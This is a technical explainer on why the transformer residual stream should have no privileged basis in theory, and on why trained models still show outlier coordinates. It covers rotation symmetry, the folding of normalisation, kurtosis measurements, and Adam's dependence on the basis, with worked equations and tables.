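# Privileged bases, outlier coordinates and the assumption of rotation invariance in interpretability

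## Why the residual stream should have no special coordinates

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers. Much of their work concerns the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In theory, the individual entries of this vector have no special meaning, because one can rotate the whole space, and the weights with it, without changing what the model computes. Yet trained models have extreme values in a few fixed entries, which the theory does not explain and which cause practical problems for methods that rely on it.

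The stream has a simple structure. Each transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes the stream after block $l$ as the token's initial embedding plus everything the attention layers and MLPs have added so far:

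$$h^l = h^0 + \sum_{i \le l} a^i + \sum_{i \le l} m^i$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

### Vectors, axes and angles

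A vector of $d$ numbers is an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. Each number is the arrow's coordinate along one axis, and the set of axes is called a basis. The same arrow has different coordinates along a different set of perpendicular axes. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one with $R^\top R = I$, converts one set of coordinates to the other. Here "rotation" means any such matrix, including those that also mirror the space.

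The dot product of two vectors is $x \cdot y = \sum_i x_i y_i$, and the length of a vector is $\|x\| = \sqrt{x \cdot x}$. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Applying a rotation $R$ to both vectors changes none of these quantities, since $(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\, y = x \cdot y$. It does change the coordinates. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.07, 7.07), which has the same length but no single large entry.

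Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors both work with directions in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation, such as the stream's value at some layer, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary direction stands for one recognisable feature of the text. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour. They often compute it as the mean activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the mean on texts that do not. To judge whether two dictionary features or two steering vectors are "the same", researchers usually measure the cosine between them.

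### The rotation argument

Elhage and Nanda's paper gives the argument in a sentence. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, turn it into a theorem with a proof. Leave normalisation aside for the moment and write one layer as

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream, $\sigma$ stands for whatever nonlinear operation the layer applies, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back. After the layer, the stream holds $x + F(x)$.

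Now insert $R^\top R$, which is the identity and so changes nothing, between the reading matrix and the stream: $W_{\text{in}}\,x = (W_{\text{in}} R^\top)(R x)$. A layer with the reading matrix $W_{\text{in}} R^\top$, given the rotated stream $Rx$, therefore computes exactly the internal numbers that the old layer computed from $x$. The nonlinearity gets the same input and returns the same output. Replace the writing matrix by $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, and the new layer satisfies

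$$F'(Rx) = R\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} R^\top R\, x) = R\,F(x)$$

The addition also preserves the rotation, because $Rx + R\,F(x) = R\,(x + F(x))$. If the stream enters a layer rotated by $R$, it leaves rotated by $R$, and the same holds for every later layer. Multiplying the embedding matrix by $R$ rotates the stream at the start. Multiplying the output head by $R^\top$ on the side that reads the stream cancels the rotation at the end, so the scores for the possible next tokens are identical to the original ones.

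The same argument applies to attention. The queries, keys and values all come from reading matrices, so they don't change. The attention pattern depends on the dot products of queries with keys, so it doesn't change either. Only the attention layer's output matrix and its output bias, if it has one, are multiplied by $R$.

A case with two coordinates and a single neuron makes this concrete. Take

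$$R = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

and let $\sigma$ be a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (3, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| Reading weights | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neuron's value, before and after the ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| Writing weights | (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) |
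| Layer's output | (0, 4) | (2.83, −2.83) |
| Stream after the layer | (3, 5) | (5.66, −1.41) |
| Output head's weights | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Final score | 8 | 8 |

The neuron reads both coordinates and writes to one in the original version, but reads one and writes to both in the rotated version. Both versions give a score of 8, and they would agree on every other input too. So the neuron's input-output behaviour can't reveal which coordinate it "really" writes to.

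*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation, points out that the embedding, every layer and the output head must all use the same rotation $R$, because they all add to or read from one stream. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation at each block, so they had to add a matrix to the path that carries the old stream past the block, to convert it from one set of axes to the next.

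### What normalisation changes

The algebra so far works for any invertible matrix $A$, not only a rotation, with $A$ in place of $R$ and $A^{-1}$ in place of $R^\top$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point for word embeddings. Applying a random linear map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. An invertible map can stretch and shear the space, so in a network without normalisation, the function it computes would not determine even the angle between two directions.

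Real transformers normalise the stream before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, which according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, divides the vector by its root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The denominator depends only on the length of $x$. A rotation preserves length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. A map that stretches some directions more than others changes the denominator by a different factor for different inputs, and no fixed matrix downstream can undo that. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore switches from general invertible matrices to orthogonal ones when its proofs include normalisation. Normalisation leaves only rotations and a uniform rescaling of the whole stream, and both preserve angles, which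 gives a reason to treat the cosine as meaningful.

In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain $\gamma_i$ after dividing. These separate gains break rotation invariance, because stretching axis 1 by 2 and axis 2 by 3 depends on the choice of axes. A single shared gain would preserve it. LayerNorm, the older variant, has separate gains and a learned shift $\beta_i$ for each coordinate, and it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which also depends on the choice of axes. In the two-coordinate example, LayerNorm without gains turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), but rotating first, normalising and then rotating back gives (0, 1.41).

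*KroQuant* (2026) reports that the largest deviation under a random rotation was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for RMSNorm, which is floating-point noise, and 0.92 for LayerNorm. The output entries typically have a size of about 1.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out how much symmetry remains if the gains are kept where they are. If no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation, an RMSNorm model allows only reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips, while a LayerNorm model allows only reorderings and one flip of all signs together. The condition seems safe to assume, since Sweeney found no two coordinates with matching gains throughout in any of five public checkpoints. Even this smaller symmetry makes coordinate labels arbitrary, because coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes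 the same function.

The full set of rotations comes back after a rewriting step that researchers call folding. The gains and shifts sit directly in front of a reading matrix, so one can multiply them in. With $\hat{x}$ for the normalised vector and $b$ for the layer's own bias,

$$W_{\text{in}}(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\beta + b\big)$$

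where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side is an ordinary reading matrix with an ordinary bias, and the normalisation in front of it has no gains left. Mean subtraction is also a fixed matrix, $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and it folds in the other direction, into whatever wrote to the stream. If the embedding and every writing matrix and bias are multiplied by $C$, each contribution has mean zero, so their sum does too, and there is nothing left to subtract. After both steps a LayerNorm transformer has become an RMSNorm transformer without gains that computes the same function, and the rotation argument applies to it in full.

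Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer whose RMSNorm had a single scale, multiplied every matrix touching the stream by a random rotation or its transpose, and measured the loss again. The loss, about 3.02 nats before the rotation, changed by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Rounding errors, the only thing the algebra ignores, therefore have little effect on the loss.

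Engineers who compress models now use the same trick routinely. SliceGPT, a pruning method, folds the normalisation, rotates the stream onto its principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and deletes the least important ones. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation to help with quantisation, which means storing numbers in very few bits. One extreme coordinate forces a coarse scale on all the others, and a rotation spreads its value across several coordinates, as with the (10, 0) above. The $R$ in the table is the smallest of the Hadamard matrices, the family QuaRot uses. The 4-bit Llama-2 70B also kept 99% of its performance. The losses in both methods come from the deleting and the rounding,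 not from the rotation. *DartQuant* (2025) builds on the same identity for language models, and *GLF-Q* (2026) applies it to vision transformers.

### Inside an MLP the coordinates do matter

The argument applies $R$ to the residual stream but not inside the layer, because an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden coordinate separately, and such an operation does not commute with rotation. For example, a ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector with the matrix from the table, it becomes (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No change to the neighbouring weights can correct this mismatch for all inputs.

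Reordering the hidden coordinates is still harmless. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which proposes running a model in a disguised basis, therefore uses a general orthogonal matrix on the residual stream but only a permutation inside the MLP. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) orders components by how much freedom they allow: permutations for elementwise nonlinearities, orthogonal maps for RMSNorm, and any invertible map where everything is linear.

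This is why interpretability researchers speak of "neurons" in an MLP but usually avoid the word for the residual stream. The MLP's activation function "breaks the symmetry", as Elhage, Hume and colleagues put it, and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the hidden coordinates. The same paper stresses that features often fail to line up even in the MLP.

### What the argument proves

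*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) calls this a parameter symmetry, meaning a transformation $g$ of the weights $\theta$ such that $f(\theta, x) = f(g\theta, x)$ for every input $x$. Each setting of a transformer's weights, once folded, belongs to a family of settings that compute the same function, one for every rotation of the residual stream. Rotations of a $d$-dimensional space have $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is about 8.4 million when $d = 4{,}096$.

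That is a theorem about the functions a transformer can express, and it does not determine which of the equivalent models training will find. To conclude that no coordinate of a trained model will look unusual, one needs a further premise, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah explicitly assume that the basis a model ends up with is arbitrary. If so, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates, contributing roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each. But training updates weights stored in one particular basis, and the algebra above does not require the update rule to treat all bases alike.

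## What "privileged basis" means and how it is measured

Whether training produces a privileged basis is an empirical question, and answering it requires a definition of "privileged". Researchers call a basis privileged when its axes differ from random directions, but they mean several kinds of difference and often switch between them. For example, Elhage and colleagues write that the coordinates of the residual stream should be no more likely than random directions to encode information, but they then measure how large the coordinates' values are.

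A basis is privileged in the architectural sense if some operation in the network treats its axes differently from other directions, as a ReLU does in an MLP's hidden layer and LayerNorm does in the residual stream. It is privileged in the statistical sense if activations are distributed differently along its axes than along random directions, for instance if a few coordinates take huge values. It is privileged in the semantic sense if single coordinates stand for concepts, so that you might be able to determine from coordinate 17 alone whether the text is in French.

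Each of these can hold without the others. An untrained LayerNorm transformer has an architecturally privileged basis, but if its embeddings are independent draws from a single Gaussian, they look the same in every rotated basis. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues trained a rotation-invariant model with a single-scale RMSNorm, and the values on its coordinates were, if anything, more heavy-tailed than in the LayerNorm version.

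In the semantic sense, a coordinate can carry a concept even if no operation depends on the axes. If a rotation-invariant model has a direction that tracks whether a film review is positive, we can rotate the model so that this direction lies along coordinate 1, which then carries that concept. If instead every coordinate carries its own concept, with strengths that vary as independent Gaussians of equal variance, the cloud of activations is perfectly round and no statistic of the activations can recover the concept axes. Conversely, a coordinate that stays near −50 whatever the text is about is statistically extreme but carries almost no information about the text.

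### Counting outliers

The outliers became widely known through efforts to run large models with 8-bit numbers. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that doing so made accuracy collapse once the models reached a certain size. They traced the problem to a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022), a more speculative blog post, gives sample values of −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 for such a coordinate, compared with ordinary values like −0.10, −0.23 or 0.08.

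Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and affects at least 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values in each sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in 6 coordinates. No model up to 13 billion parameters had more than 7 such coordinates. Nearly every outlier coordinate was either always positive or always negative. The pattern also appeared in models from three training codebases, so a software bug is an unlikely explanation.

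The paper set the size threshold at 6 because 8-bit storage stopped hurting the model once every coordinate above that size was handled separately. It chose the 25% rule so that exactly one coordinate would qualify in its smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The counts therefore depend partly on these criteria. The apparent suddenness of the effect depends on what it is plotted against. The share of affected layers jumps from 65% to 100% between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but it rises smoothly when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

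Dettmers and colleagues call each coordinate a "feature", a word that interpretability researchers use for a concept the model represents. The criteria for "emergent features" concern only the size of the values, although the term can sound like a claim about meaning.

Other definitions look at weights instead of activations. *BERT Busters* (2021), a study of BERT-type models, picks out coordinates whose LayerNorm gain and shift both lie at least 3 standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. The same thresholds didn't work well for every model, so the paper relaxed them to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to 2 standard deviations for RoBERTa. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) computes the norm of the row or column that corresponds to each residual stream coordinate in the attention weight matrices. It flags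 coordinates more than 4 standard deviations above the mean and calls them persistent if they recur in three or more layers. Weight size and activation size are different quantities, though large weights on a coordinate make large activations there more likely.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates at each layer that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, roughly 2% to 5% of the total, and the number grew with depth.

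The outlier counts for this small model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one aren't comparable, because the two papers used different criteria. Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if it had one large value among some 131,000 tokens, while Dettmers and colleagues required large values at 6% of positions and in a quarter of the layers. They also measured different vectors. Dettmers and colleagues looked at those entering the attention and MLP matrices, most of which have just been normalised, while Elhage and colleagues looked at the residual stream itself. Differences in scale affect how many coordinates pass a fixed threshold. If every activation doubled in size, more coordinates would pass 6 even though the shape of the distribution hadn't changed.

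### The kurtosis test

For this reason Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure without a threshold, and they settled on kurtosis. For the entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of one token's vector, with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives large entries far more weight than small ones. The denominator removes the scale, so doubling the vector leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The kurtosis is 1 if half the entries are +1 and half are −1, about 3 if the entries are drawn from a Gaussian, and nearly $d$ if only one entry is non-zero. Elhage and colleagues compute $\kappa$ across the coordinates of each token and then average over many tokens.

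Why should an ordinary basis give 3? If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction relative to the axes. The standard way to draw a random direction is to take $d$ independent numbers $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian and divide by the length of the resulting vector. That length is close to $\sqrt{d}$, so each entry of the direction is close to $g_i/\sqrt{d}$: a Gaussian number with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. An activation is a sum of such directions $u_k$ with strengths $a_k$, and therefore

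$$x_i = \sum_k a_k\,u_{k,i} \;\approx\; \text{a draw from } \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k a_k^2\right)$$

A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, and every coordinate has the same variance, so the $d$ entries of the vector look like $d$ draws from one Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. This holds for any feature strengths, even if most are zero, because the randomness comes from the feature directions and not from the text.

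A random rotation sends any vector to a random point on the sphere of the same radius. By the same reasoning, the expected kurtosis after rotation is exactly $3d/(d+2)$ if we ignore the small correction for the mean, or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates. This holds for every vector, so a value near 3 after rotation only confirms that the measure behaves as intended, and the evidence about the model comes from the value before rotation.

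Elhage and colleagues describe their values before rotation as "wildly non-Gaussian", and after a fixed random rotation they measured a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing models, makes the same comparison for LLaMA-2 7B at the inputs to the matrices that read the residual stream. The kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was about 3 in all layers after it.

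In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models of several sizes and measured kurtosis for the first token of each sequence separately from the rest. Their models used a single-scale RMSNorm, so here too the basis is statistically privileged even though the stream's normalisation gives no architectural cause for it. The last two columns of the table show the number of coordinates divided by the paper's kurtosis values.

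| Parameters | Coordinates $d$ | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | $d/\kappa$, first token | $d/\kappa$, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 512 | 313.8 | 77.9 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 130M | 768 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 350M | 1,024 | 820.3 | 161.8 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,656.5 | 351.9 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

If $k$ coordinates of equal magnitude made up the whole vector, the kurtosis would be about $d/k$. So $d/\kappa$ estimates the number of dominant coordinates, which is between one and two on the first token and about six on the others. The estimate is rough because the kurtosis values are averages over all layers. Kurtosis on the other tokens more than quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of dominant coordinates barely changes, so most of the increase comes from the greater width of the larger models.

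### What a high or low kurtosis leaves open

A high value does rule out an arbitrary basis, in the statistical sense. It's tempting to go further and conclude that the model's features line up with the coordinates. Kaul and colleagues give a calculation that shows why this doesn't follow, although they use it to explain why larger models have higher kurtosis. They model an activation as Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, plus an extra amount $\alpha$ in one coordinate. For $\alpha = d$, the kurtosis is

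$$\kappa = d - 4 + \frac{12}{d} - \frac{6}{d^2}$$

That is about 1,276 for a stream of 1,280 coordinates. Their general formula also covers smaller outliers. With 1,280 coordinates, an $\alpha$ of 6 raises the kurtosis only from 3 to 4.0, but an $\alpha$ of 10 raises it to 9.7, 20 to 75 and 60 to almost 700. In each case the other 1,279 coordinates are noise that looks the same in every basis.

Suppose instead that each of the model's 1,280 coordinates carries its own concept. If each concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with a Gaussian strength when present and zero otherwise, the kurtosis is $3/p$. For $p = 4\%$ this is 75, the same value that one meaningless coordinate at 20 standard deviations produces.

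The test can also miss a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove the basis is ordinary, because features that line up with the axes could have Gaussian strengths. They consider this unlikely, since they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent on most tokens. But sparsity doesn't always raise the kurtosis above 3. Suppose each coordinate is 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise $+\sqrt{3}$ or $-\sqrt{3}$ with equal probability. The variance is 1 and the average fourth power is $9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 3$, so the kurtosis is exactly 3. The axes are still special, because they are the only directions along which the activation takes just three values.

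Deleting the largest coordinates and computing the kurtosis of the rest would help separate the effect of a few outliers from general alignment with the basis. Elhage and colleagues didn't report that measurement. Kaul and colleagues' data are a partial substitute because they separate the first token, which is the most extreme position, from the others, but they still include the most extreme coordinates. Without the first token, kurtosis falls by a factor of about 4 to 5 but stays far above 3, so the first token only partly explains the high kurtosis.

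Dettmers and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the remaining coordinates, because their compression method removes the outlier coordinates and processes them separately. They compared rounding that assumes values are symmetric around zero with rounding that adapts to asymmetric values. At 13 billion parameters, symmetric rounding gave a perplexity of 16.48 without the separation, and adaptive rounding gave 13.47 (lower is better). When the outliers were processed separately, both gave 12.45, the same as the uncompressed model. They infer that the remaining values are symmetric. In the blog post, Dettmers goes further and describes 99.9% of the coordinates as normally distributed. If that is right, removing the outliers should bring the kurtosis close to 3. But symmetric values can still be heavy-tailed, and he warns that many of the blog post's observations are less robust than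 the paper's.

### Do single coordinates mean anything?

Testing the semantic sense requires looking at the text, which none of these measurements does. Cunningham and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) with automated interpretability scoring. A language model describes when a direction is active, and the score measures how well that description predicts the activations. They compared 150 directions from each of five sources: their sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the stream's coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The dictionary features scored far higher than the rest.

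This result became a standard argument for sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show whether the basis is privileged in the semantic sense, meaning that coordinates are easier to interpret than random directions. A learned dictionary can be easier to interpret than both, whether or not the basis is privileged in this sense. For coordinates and random directions, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced negative activations with zero. An outlier coordinate that is always negative would therefore be zero on every token, leaving nothing to predict from a description.

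A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), evaluates causal effects instead of descriptions. It tests whether a method can find where a model keeps a particular variable, such as which of two people in a sentence will receive a gift. The test replaces the value at the proposed location with the value from a different input. If the location is right, the model's answer should change as if only that variable had changed. On tasks with names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the standard coordinates of the hidden vector. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn its own rotated directions, did best.

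That counts against sparse autoencoders, but it only weakly supports the view that individual coordinates are meaningful. A hidden vector's coordinates can jointly represent a variable without any single coordinate representing it, and the success of learned rotations suggests that the variables mostly lie at an angle to the axes. Kaul and colleagues observe that the same outlier coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and hypothesise that these coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of the text. This remains a hypothesis because a coordinate that is always large could still vary slightly around its large value in informative ways.

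### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

Some work uses "privileged" for structures unrelated to the stored axes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) apply the word to a narrow set of directions that they believe mediate between a model's deeper computation and its immediate prediction. Guda (2026) takes the output head's row for the token the model is about to predict, removes that direction from the stream, and sorts the rest by how much it varies across prompts.

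The claim that this ordering is privileged rests partly on interventions during text generation. When Guda scrambled the group of directions with the most variance at every step, the output changed at the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling 12 random directions took about 23 tokens on average to change the output. Some of that gap is expected, because rotating components that vary a lot probably moves the activation further than rotating ones that hardly vary.

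Guda contrasts this with the fixed coordinates of Elhage and colleagues. Rotating the whole model changes its coordinates but preserves the angles between the output head's rows and the directions of greatest variance. A model could therefore have all of Guda's structure and still show a kurtosis of 3 on its coordinates. At a minimum, Guda requires privileged geometry to be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream. This requirement is weak, because any activations that vary more in some directions than in others would meet it, whatever basis they were stored in.

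## Why training puts outliers on coordinates

The rotation argument also applies to training. Suppose the initial weights in each matrix are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, which is a common choice, and that training is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the initial weights rotates the trained model in the same way. Rotated Gaussian weights are exactly as likely as the original ones, so every rotated version of the trained model is as likely as the one we got. An extreme value would then be very unlikely to fall on a single coordinate.

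Outliers in trained models sit on single coordinates, so some part of training must treat the coordinates differently from other directions. The main candidates are the normalisation layers, numerical rounding, and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Elhage and colleagues tested normalisation and rounding, found that neither explains the outliers, and tentatively concluded that the optimiser causes them.

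### Normalisation and rounding

Outliers can form without an axis-dependent normalisation such as LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm, which doesn't depend on the axes, and its activations had tails at least as heavy as those of the LayerNorm model at the same loss. Axis-dependent normalisation can still make outliers worse. In a 130-million-parameter model, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 245 with LayerNorm, 230 with an RMSNorm that has a separate gain for each coordinate, and 140 with an RMSNorm that has a single gain.

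Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed the rounding hypothesis. Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits. A common 16-bit format, for example, can only represent numbers about 0.03 apart near 60, so adding 0.01 to 60 gives 60. A model that kept its large features on a few coordinates and its small features on the others would lose less information to rounding, so training might favour it.

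If so, rotating a trained model should raise its loss, because a rotation mixes large and small features in every coordinate. But in the experiment described earlier, Elhage and colleagues rotated their trained model and the loss barely changed. This result is evidence against the claim that a trained model relies on its coordinates.

That test covers only a finished model. Gradients also span many orders of magnitude, and rounding them during training could favour some axes. So Elhage and colleagues trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer reads the stream through the same matrix $R^\top$ and writes back through $R$. If $x$ is the stream and $F$ is a layer, the update is

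$$x_{\text{new}} = x + R\,F(R^\top x)$$

With $y = R^\top x$, this becomes $y_{\text{new}} = y + F(y)$, which is an ordinary transformer. In exact arithmetic, $y$ would go through training just as the stream of an unrotated model does. But the computer adds and rounds the numbers in $x$, while the stored weights act on $y$. So the outliers should appear on the coordinates of $x$ if rounding in the stream causes them, and on the coordinates of $y$ if the cause is how training changes the stored weights.

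The outliers appeared on the coordinates of $y$. The kurtosis of $x$ was almost exactly 3, while $y$ had tails about as heavy as the original model's.

In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write has its own random rotation, so no two layers share axes. The stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and even the vectors entering the MLPs, measured in each layer's own basis, had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. A single layer therefore has a small effect, and large outliers appear only when all the layers use the same axes. Both models also reached the same loss as the original, so a transformer does not need outlier coordinates.

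These results don't quite rule out the rounding hypothesis, because even in the rotated models the computer still rounds the weights and their gradients in the basis that stores them. Elhage and colleagues consider the case against the hypothesis strong but "not completely airtight". Their evidence that the optimiser causes the outliers is indirect. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation, but they didn't train a model with a different optimiser.

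### How Adam depends on the basis

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a multiple of the gradient $g$ from the weights $w$. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t \odot g_t$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

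The hats denote a correction for starting both averages at zero, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam does the squaring, square root and division separately for each weight, so a weight whose gradient is consistently small moves about as far as one whose gradient is consistently large.

On the first step, $\hat m$ is $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g \odot g$, so each weight moves by $g/|g|$, the sign of its gradient. The table shows this for two weights with gradient (3, 1), leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign.

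| | SGD | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the stored basis | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient after a 45-degree rotation | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in the rotated basis | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) |
| That step, rotated back | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), and we compute the first training step either in the original basis or in one rotated by 45 degrees. SGD changes the weights in the same way in both cases. Adam moves both weights equally if the step is computed in the original basis, but only the first weight if it is computed in the rotated one. The results differ because Adam scales each coordinate of the step using its squared gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation. Squaring (3, 1) and then rotating gives (5.66, 7.07), but rotating and then squaring gives (2, 8).

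Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that SGD is rotation-equivariant. In rotated coordinates, the chain rule turns the gradient $\nabla f(w)$ into $R\,\nabla f(w)$, so a step from $Rw$ leads to

$$Rw - \eta R\,\nabla f(w) = R\,\big(w - \eta\nabla f(w)\big)$$

which is the ordinary step, rotated. Momentum, the practice of averaging past gradients, preserves this property because a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum.

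Adam does commute with one small class of rotations, those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering coordinates only reorders their squared gradients, and flipping a sign leaves the square unchanged. With random initial weights, nothing in Adam distinguishes coordinate 17 from coordinate 203. So although the outlier predictably lies on a coordinate, which coordinate it lies on is arbitrary.

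Maes and colleagues tested whether Adam's training speed depends on the stored basis by rotating gradients before passing them to Adam and rotating its steps back. Rotating all parameters together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small image model. But GPT-2 didn't slow down when they rotated only within the weights feeding each neuron. In a matrix that reads the residual stream, rotating the stream mixes these same weights, so the result fits with the unchanged loss of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models. GPT-2 even trained faster when Maes and colleagues derived the rotation from the gradients themselves. They measured training speed rather than outliers, but Adam doesn't seem to depend on the stream's stored axes in particular.

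### Which optimisers respect the rotation

Other optimisers apply different rules to the gradient, and Singh gives an exact criterion for those that use only the current gradient matrix $G$. Such an update $\Phi$ satisfies $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q$ for every orthogonal $Q$ precisely when it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

where $H$ is any matrix that depends only on $GG^\top$. One direction is easy to check. Since $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$, the rotation leaves $H$ unchanged and simply passes through. This covers matrices that read the stream, which a rotation multiplies on the right. For those that write to it, we can apply the same test to the transpose.

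SGD passes, with $H$ a constant. Muon, a newer optimiser, also passes. It computes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ of its averaged gradient and uses $UV^\top$ as the step. Rotating the gradient on one side rotates only $U$ or $V$, so the step rotates in the same way. Shampoo, which rescales a gradient matrix $G$ using running sums of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, passes because these sums rotate along with the gradient. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor fail because they all apply a nonlinear operation entry by entry.

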